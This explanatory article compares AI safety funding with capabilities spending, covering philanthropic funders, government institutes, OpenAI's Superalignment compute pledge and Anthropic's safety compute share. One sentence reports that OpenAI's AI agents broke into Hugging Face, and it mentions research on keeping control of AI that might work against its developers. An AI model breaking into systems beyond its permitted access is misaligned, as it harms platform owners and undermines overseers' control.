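# AI safety funding and its ratio to spending on AI capabilities

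## What counts as AI safety spending, and what is it compared with?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Foundations, governments and AI companies support it with money, staff time and compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. The companies and their backers also spend heavily on making AI systems more capable. People who worry about the imbalance often express it as a safety-to-capabilities ratio, which is safety spending divided by some measure of capabilities spending, written as 1 to N. N depends heavily on what is counted as safety spending and what is counted as capabilities spending.

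In a well-known comparison, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that "humanity spends more on ice cream every year" than on making sure its own technologies do not destroy it. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) quotes the sentence in full. In the book's endnote, Ord gives an ice cream figure of $60 billion for 2018, from the market research firm IMARC Group. He puts spending aimed at reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) on the order of $100 million a year for roughly the same time. The ratio is about 600 to 1.

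Estimates of the ice cream market vary a good deal. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Ice cream manufacturing, environmental impact and market data* gives $70–80 billion for 2021, while Dairy Industries' *Everybody loves ice cream* (2026) cites a Grand View Research figure of $121.35 billion for 2025. Some of that rise probably comes from differences in the firms' methods. The choice of estimate hardly affects the comparison, because the ice cream market is several hundred times larger than AI safety spending.

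Ord's claim covers all dangerous technologies, including AI. He repeated it at a seminar of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, then discussed nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI (Lacey, *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*). AI is the largest danger on his list. In an interview, he put the chance of losing our future to it this century at about one in ten, against one in thirty for engineered pandemics (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). But AI safety accounted for only part of the $100 million. His book separately compares spending on AI alone, with billions of dollars going into capabilities and tens of millions into safety, which is much closer to the ratio at issue here.

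Ice cream is a good choice for showing neglect, because everyone agrees that it is a small pleasure. If it gets 600 times the money, it's hard to believe that anyone weighed the risks and settled on the present amount. But the comparison doesn't show what the right amount would be. That depends on how much danger the next dollar removes and whether there are capable people to spend it, neither of which would change if ice cream sales halved. The book's other famous comparison has the same limit. Times Higher Education also reports that the international body that upholds the ban on biological weapons has a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. This doesn't settle whether the body needs $3 million or $300 million. When Ord does suggest a level, he bases it on global GDP. According to Lacey, he proposes 1% as a start, which would be more than ten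 times the ice cream market.

### Where safety spending begins and ends

AI safety spending here means money or computing power spent on preventing serious harm from AI. In the narrow sense, it covers only catastrophic risks, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In the broad sense, it also covers reliability, everyday misuse and the safeguards companies build into their products. Capabilities spending is money or computing power spent on making AI systems more capable.

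It would be convenient if each kind of work fell on one side of the line, but most kinds straddle it:

| Work | Safety in the narrow sense | Safety in the broad sense only | Not safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability research (studying a model's internal workings) | Looking for signs that a model is deceiving its overseers | Finding out why a model treats similar loan applicants differently | Looking for parts of a model to remove so that it runs faster |
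| Training a chatbot to refuse | Refusing to help design a pathogen | Refusing to write harassing messages | Keeping a shop's chatbot on the subject of the shop |
| Cybersecurity | Stopping a hostile group from stealing a dangerous model | Stopping attackers from tricking a chatbot into leaking a user's data | Protecting the payroll system |
| Model testing | Checking whether a model can evade human control | Measuring how often a model invents facts | Measuring coding skill for a product launch |

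Safety spending is distinguished from capabilities spending by the purpose of the work, which budgets rarely record. A single round of training can teach a chatbot to refuse requests for help with making pathogens or writing harassing messages, and to be more helpful with everything else. Any division of that training's cost between safety and capabilities is a convention. Companies that want to look careful have a reason to define safety broadly, while their critics have a reason to define it narrowly, so a figure for safety spending means little until its author says which definition it uses.

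Investment statistics also blur the line. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, groups AI infrastructure, models, research and governance into one category, which was the largest in private AI investment in 2025 at $143.2 billion. That total includes any investment in governance but consists largely of other things.

### Money promised and money paid

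Timing causes a second kind of confusion. A commitment is money promised, often over several years, while a disbursement is money paid out. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (since 2025 its name has been Coefficient Giving), announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Counted as a commitment, this adds $30 million to 2017 and nothing to the next two years. Counted as disbursements, it adds $10 million to each year. Both counts are legitimate, but a table that mixes them can show a boom and a collapse where the actual flow of money was flat. (The grant also runs into the problem of purpose. It was general support for a laboratory that was building more capable AI as well as studying its risks, so a strict count of safety spending would leave some of it out.)

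Spending commitments on the capabilities side are much larger and just as easy to misread. Stanford HAI lists a $300 billion cloud contract that OpenAI signed with Oracle in September 2025. It runs for five years starting in 2027, so it averages $60 billion a year and added nothing to OpenAI's costs for 2025. The same list includes Stargate, a data center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others, which plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. Comparing one year of safety grants with the whole Oracle contract makes the gap look five times as wide as comparing them with the contract's annual average.

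### Three substitutes for capabilities spending

No public statistic measures capabilities spending directly, so people who calculate a ratio use figures published for other purposes. These are usually total corporate investment in AI, the capital expenditure of the big technology companies, or the research budgets of the companies that build the leading models.

Corporate investment is the broadest of these. Stanford HAI puts it at $581.69 billion for 2025, up 129.9% from about $253 billion in 2024. The total adds up four types of deal:

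- private investment in AI companies, such as venture capital rounds ($344.66 billion)
- mergers and acquisitions ($214.44 billion)
- purchases of minority stakes
- public offerings of shares

Acquisitions distort the total as a measure of capabilities spending, because the money goes to the acquired company's previous owners and the purchase itself pays for no new research. They make up more than a third of the 2025 total, and include OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of io, a hardware startup. Private investment is a better measure, but it covers AI businesses of every kind, including $11.75 billion for medicine and healthcare. Only about half of it ($170.9 billion) went to generative AI companies. Companies may also hold on to what they raise. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025 and spent about $16 billion on compute that year.

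The same total leaves out a great deal that clearly does make AI more capable. As Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) explains, the series excludes companies' internal research, their capital expenditure, public funding and all publicly traded companies. Google's spending on its own models is therefore missing. So is the money that the Chinese state channels through government funds, which Stanford HAI puts at $184 billion for AI firms between 2000 and 2023. (There is also a trap in the units. Our World in Data republishes the series in constant 2021 dollars, so its totals do not match the ones above.)

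Figures for capital expenditure fill part of that gap. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centers and the chips inside them. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The research group Epoch AI reports that capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year, and that the companies have signaled similar growth for 2026. At that rate the four would spend roughly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure across all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

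Most of this builds capacity that many different users share. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's AI compute is used by frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its data for OpenAI were unusually good because OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents. That capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia data center chip. Chipmakers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, but chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running, and if it is six months, about 12 million. OpenAI's share of the chips in operation was therefore around 10 to 15%. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work, though even a sizable error would leave OpenAI with a modest share.

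The five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world total. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Google's own models for corporate clients. At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 gave roughly half to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Most people who ask whether safety research is keeping up with the frontier are not thinking of recommender systems, although a better one is arguably a more capable AI.

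Capital expenditure also comes before the work it makes possible, since a data center that a company pays for in 2026 will train and serve models for years afterward. It excludes researchers' salaries.

Research budgets come closest to measuring spending on AI capabilities. The useful figure is R&D compute, the computing a company uses for research and development rather than for serving customers. According to data compiled by Epoch AI and charted by Stanford HAI, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and another $8 billion on serving its users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving users. So even at a frontier company, a large part of compute spending goes to serving customers. If OpenAI splits its chips between the two uses in the same proportion as its spending, its research used between 5 and 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

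OpenAI's and Anthropic's R&D compute adds up to $12.4 billion, which surely understates capabilities spending. The figure covers only compute, not salaries, and only two companies. Spending by Google's and Meta's AI divisions is much harder to establish because their compute is mixed with their parent companies' other computing. A smaller error inflates the figure, because safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also run their experiments on R&D compute, so it includes some safety spending.

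The figure is also quickly becoming outdated. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 amount. If research kept its 2025 share, OpenAI alone would spend around $25 billion on research compute. I would treat that as a loose guess, since research fell from about 69% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to 51% in 2025, and its share may well have fallen again.

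For 2025, the same safety budget could be divided by $581.69 billion, $410 billion or $12.4 billion. The largest figure is 47 times the smallest, so two people who agree on safety spending can still report ratios that differ by that factor.

Adding corporate investment and capital expenditure together to get a fuller total counts some spending twice. If an investor puts a billion dollars into Anthropic, that counts as private investment. Anthropic rents most of its compute from cloud companies, including Amazon, whose campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s for it at the end of 2025. Amazon's spending on the buildings and chips counts as capital expenditure, and Anthropic uses the investor's money to pay rent on them, so the same data center is included in both totals. Corporate investment and capital expenditure for 2025 add up to about $990 billion, and it is unclear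 from the public figures how much of that is counted twice.

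## How much do foundations and governments spend on AI safety?

In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all of the world's AI safety work. Together they spent $1.75 million. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), from the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimates $3.28 million for the whole field in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017.

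That estimate covers only organizations that aim to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and it is meant to count money in the year they spent it, not the year a donor promised it. For companies, it multiplies rough guesses about researchers' time by $300,000 per researcher, around ten times the cost of a lightly funded researcher at a nonprofit. Several key researchers had just moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so part of the growth came from counting the same people at a higher cost.

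### Coefficient Giving's billion

As the field grew, Open Philanthropy became its main donor. Open Philanthropy's grants database shows about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. The organization has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone.

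Safety funding certainly grew enormously between 2016 and 2026, but the apparent increase of about 150-fold is unreliable because the figures measure different things. The 2016 figure covers spending by the entire field, including companies. The 2023 figure covers one donor's published grants, and the later ones cover that donor's commitments across a wider range of work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its grants for technical AI safety at $46 million in 2024, which matches the 2023 figure only by coincidence.

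For 2025 alone, there are four defensible answers to the question of how much Coefficient Giving gave:

- $157 million for technical AI safety, according to the same letter
- $324.3 million in the public list of grants from its main AI fund
- $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to the September post
- $409 million, if the main AI fund's list is added to that of a second fund for global catastrophic risks

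The last figure comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the public grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on November 1, 2026.

The public lists also lag well behind funding decisions. At the time of that update, they showed $286.9 million for 2026 from the two funds combined, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. They omitted its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new organization that Geoffrey Irving leads. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. That grant is almost as large as everything Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024.

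Several other big grants run for more than one year. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. These two grants add about $138 million to the year's commitments, but only about $58 million a year to what the groups can spend.

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for speeding up. The first is that AI systems powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, sooner than many experts had expected. The second is that it expects many new donors and wants organizations to be ready for them. Because hiring and planning take time, money now is worth more than money in two years. The second reason would hold even if AI progress slowed, as long as the new donors still came.

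In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its annual letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff time was scarce and starting new organizations takes a lot of it. Six months later, its AI giving was on track to nearly triple. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It says that staff time is still its main constraint. Manifund estimates that it has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, or more than $13 million of 2026 commitments per person.

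### The other funders

Manifund's digest also covers a dozen other funders. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss foundation. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and focuses on Europe and Asia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Commons, which launched in 2026, runs a similar process for several donors.

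| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Target for money "mobilized" |
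| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M | Mostly estimates |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

The smaller funders are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. The figures for these funders are also rough. Manifund expects $40 million from the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, based on private communications, but the estimate in its own grants database is $25 million. The GTR fund's $10 million is one year's share of a €50 million commitment that could take three to seven years to pay out.

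The total for 2025 is fairly reliable. It would be $508 million if Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million replaced the $409 million. The total for 2026 is much less reliable because four of the largest rows are targets or guesses.

The OpenAI Foundation's row is the least certain. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), but Manifund counts none of that as AI safety. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", one of the three priority programs on its website. It had not published a list of those grants by November 1. The program covers the safety of AI models, defenses against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people, so some of the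 money would count as safety spending only in the broad sense, and some might not count at all.

The foundation's headline figures also measure money committed rather than money paid out. By late September it had approved more than $750 million in grants across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites.

The other three rows have problems of their own:

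- Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.
- Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers animal welfare and its work on reason and democracy.
- Astralis had mobilized more than $60 million by August. Its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027, so some of the money it raises in 2026 may not reach anyone until the year after.

If the OpenAI Foundation completes only the $130 million, Astralis stays at $60 million, and Longview and Macroscopic repeat their 2025 giving, the 2026 total would be about $1.48 billion instead of $1.85 billion. That is still more than two and a half times the 2025 total.

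Double counting probably has little effect on the total. Some funders on the list give to others, as when Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. But BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund account for only $23 million of the 2026 total, so removing all three would lower it by about 1%. Overlap among the bigger funders could be larger, since Longview mostly recommends grants that other people fund, though Manifund doesn't expect overlaps to change the overall picture.

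In the other direction, Manifund's table omits the Future of Life Institute, which lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025. It also omits the Navigation Fund, which once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have materialized, and the announcement has disappeared from the fund's website. Campaign money doesn't belong in the totals either, because it pays for electing candidates and not for safety work, but it is no longer small. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and donors spent $48 million on US races in the 2026 election cycle.

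### A few fortunes, many of them tied to AI

Coefficient Giving's share of Manifund's total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, or only to about 67% on the more cautious assumptions above. In both cases, most philanthropic money for AI safety passes through Coefficient Giving.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, is the organization's largest funding partner. Other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. Moskovitz also provided $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Tallinn provided $34.10 million. The fund had recommended $34.33 million in 2025, so nearly all its growth came from Moskovitz joining. He is also one of the donors to Lightcone Commons, so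 a table that lists these funders separately makes the field's sources of money look more varied than they are.

AI safety has already lost one large donor. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the wealth of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. That was about 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 and the fund closed, so grantees lost money they were expecting. Many recipients of grants made after August 11 also had to return money they had already received in the bankruptcy process.

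Today's donors don't depend on cryptocurrency, but many depend on AI companies. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, which entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing described by Slashdot. If OpenAI's value collapsed, the foundation's capacity to give would collapse too.

Moskovitz's wealth is more mixed. He was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, and his stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public in November 2026, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). If he is right, a crash would threaten the funding from Coefficient Giving,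 the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which together make up about 70% of the expected 2026 total.

Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose roughly 80% of their value within two years. One commenter passed on a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is only partly reassuring, because share prices could fall due to competition or a recession while research continued, and the models already in use would remain.

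The next wave of money would deepen the dependence. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure covers all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and says the company's safety research will stay in-house.

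Dependence on AI wealth also calls into question the independence of AI safety work. OpenAI brought in an outside group, Redwood Research, to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood relies on funding from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes a financial interest from its AI policy grants but doesn't protect them from a crash.

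### Government institutes and research programs

Manifund's totals exclude government budgets. Public spending on AI safety is harder to estimate because government bodies combine research with other duties.

The UK's funding shows why government spending on AI safety is hard to measure. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute. The £100 million was a launch commitment, not an annual budget, and the taskforce's remit included international coordination, regulation and communication about AI risk as well as research.

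Similar institutes elsewhere also have mixed duties. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards agency, tests models and works on standards. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Canada's AI Safety Institute puts more of its effort into research. Testing, standards and enforcement all count as safety spending in the broad sense, but an estimate of government spending on research into catastrophic risks would have to exclude most of it.

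Research grants are easier to classify, but it's often unclear who funded them. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but nobody has published how much each contributed. Adding the whole fund to Manifund's total would count some philanthropic money twice and label some corporate money as public. The fund is also modest by 2026 standards, since Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times as large.

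The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computer science, planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. A quarter of that money came from Open Philanthropy.

A newer American program, AI Forge, is run jointly by the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It funds university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (evidence that a system will behave as it should). Awards in its second cycle, which had a November 6, 2026 deadline for abstracts, are worth about $1.5 million each and last one year. The grant to Resolution is more than 100 times that size.

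Some support for public research comes as computing power instead of money. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made a five-year commitment of computing power, which it values at $250 million, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that would be $50 million a year, more than the total funding of the Alignment Project, though computing power can't be used for researchers' salaries.

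## How much do AI companies put into safety, and did OpenAI keep its 20% pledge?

The best-known promise of safety resources from an AI company was also for computing power. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to put "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" into the problem over those four years. Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

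People disagree about whether OpenAI kept this promise, partly because they disagree about what it was.

### What OpenAI promised

The 20% applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. Many people took it to mean 20% of all the company's compute. The South China Morning Post described it as a share of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include everything the company would buy until 2027. In 2026, Tech Brew described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The size of the fixed amount is also a little uncertain, because "secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also chips it had reserved for later.

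The pledge was even vaguer about timing. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The choice of reading matters a lot because OpenAI's compute grows so fast. Suppose that the July 2023 stock, running for one year, provides 100 units of compute, and that the company's total triples every year. OpenAI then has 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. If it spreads the pledged 20 units evenly over the four years, it owes 5 units a year, which is 5% of its compute in the first year but only 0.2% in the fourth. The table gives the corresponding percentages for other readings.

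| Reading of the pledge | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the July 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 20% of the July 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% of that stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% of all compute, old and new | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

*Share of OpenAI's current compute owed in each year, starting in July, if its compute triples annually.*

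Tripling is a reasonable assumption. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. Newer chips usually do more work per dollar, so the compute has probably grown faster than the spending. In that case, the figures in the first three rows would shrink even faster.

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, so the same growth rate implies that it spent about $1.8 billion in 2023. At the 2023 level, a pledge of 5% a year would cost about $90 million annually, or $360 million over four years, while 20% a year would cost $1.4 billion over the same period. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, described the promised compute as potentially worth more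 than a billion dollars. That fits 20% a year much better than 5%, unless OpenAI had reserved a lot of compute that it wasn't yet paying for.

The pledged compute was for superintelligence alignment, not safety in general, and it could go to more than one team. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", including by helping to deploy new methods. The announcement described the team's work as an addition to what OpenAI was already doing about the safety of ChatGPT, misuse, disinformation and bias, so compute for that existing work shouldn't count toward the 20%.

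### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just left, and the company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 in all.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The team instead received a much smaller share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers who need more between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

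The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough standing to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortages existed from the start. The New Yorker's account supports this, reporting that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, OpenAI had never set aside the compute, and the boardroom fight made the shortages worse.

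Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that the team actually got between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four were anonymous and may include some of the same people, so they can't be counted as ten separate sources. But Leike said much the same under his own name, writing in his resignation posts that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder and harder to do.

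On the less demanding reading of the pledge, OpenAI's shortfall is smaller than the tenfold or greater gap between 1 to 2% and the promised 20%. If OpenAI's compute tripled steadily over that first year, 1 to 2% of it would average roughly 2 to 4% of the July 2023 stock, while spreading the pledge evenly would have required 5%. That is still a shortfall, and old chips make it worse. The 1 to 2% also covers only one team, and other teams at OpenAI may have done work on superintelligence alignment that these sources didn't see.

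The shortage mattered because the team's plan depended on compute. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a vast scale. Even at $90 million a year, the pledge would have given each of 25 people about $3.6 million of computing. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

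### OpenAI's defense

Later in 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured, over "a multi-year period". It added that it continued to uphold the commitment, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". OpenAI did not say in its reply how much of that compute it had already used.

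The reply replaced the pledge's four years with an unspecified number of years, which removed the deadline. It also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which would let OpenAI count work such as stopping ChatGPT from writing harassing messages. It did not correct the senators' impression that the pledge covered 20% of all OpenAI's computing resources.

OpenAI does have a point about the team, since it said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. One critic who first accused the company of rewriting history later accepted this, but still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge because it had given the Superalignment team neither the compute nor a plan for when the team would get it.

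Mowshowitz is harsher, calling the promise "both valuable and load bearing and then massively broken". He complains that OpenAI came up with the promise, let people act on it, and then told them it had never been realistic. Leike described it to the New Yorker as "a pretty effective retention tool", which makes this charge hard to dismiss. The announcement gave researchers who cared about safety an immediate reason to stay, while the company could put off most of the cost until 2027.

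The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027. Even if OpenAI had provided nothing until the final year, it could still provide all 20 units then, using about 0.7% of that year's compute. So it can still keep the pledge under the reading that requires the least compute, whatever happened to the Superalignment team.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring increases its compute needs by about a fifth, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure covers only monitoring and doesn't show what OpenAI has done with the 20% it promised in 2023. But if all safety work counted toward the pledge, the pledge would require little. Monitoring 1% of OpenAI's compute, at a 20% overhead, would use 0.2% of the total, which is all the pledge would require in its fourth year if the promised compute were spread evenly over time.

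On this evidence, OpenAI didn't give the Superalignment team what its members believed it had promised. Whether OpenAI breaks the literal pledge depends on what it does by July 2027, and outsiders will know only if it publishes how much compute it used and for what.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic used about 6% of its R&D compute for safety in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company released the figure on September 17, along with measures of how much AI research its own AI does and how well it oversees its AI agents. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Anthropic argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could therefore help to enforce such a slowdown (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic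 details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It plans to let outside evaluators check its numbers.

The 6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because it excludes the compute used to serve customers. Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that proportion still held in July 2026, safety used about 3.6% of Anthropic's total compute. This is more than the Superalignment team reportedly got, but it covers a whole company rather than one team. It is also far more than OpenAI's pledge would require in 2026 under any reading that counts only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

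Anthropic's safety compute may be worth roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, about as much as the total Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If 60% went to research and 6% of that to safety, safety compute would come to about $360 million a quarter, or $1.4 billion a year. If research had fallen to 40% as the company served more customers, the figure would be just under $1 billion a year. These estimates assume that the week was typical and that an hour of computing costs the same for safety as for other research.

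One week is weak evidence of a typical share, though, because training a frontier model can occupy a large part of a company's chips for weeks and then stop. If a single training run was using half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, the same safety work would make up 12% of the remaining compute once the run finished. A year of weekly figures would show whether 6% is high or low for Anthropic.

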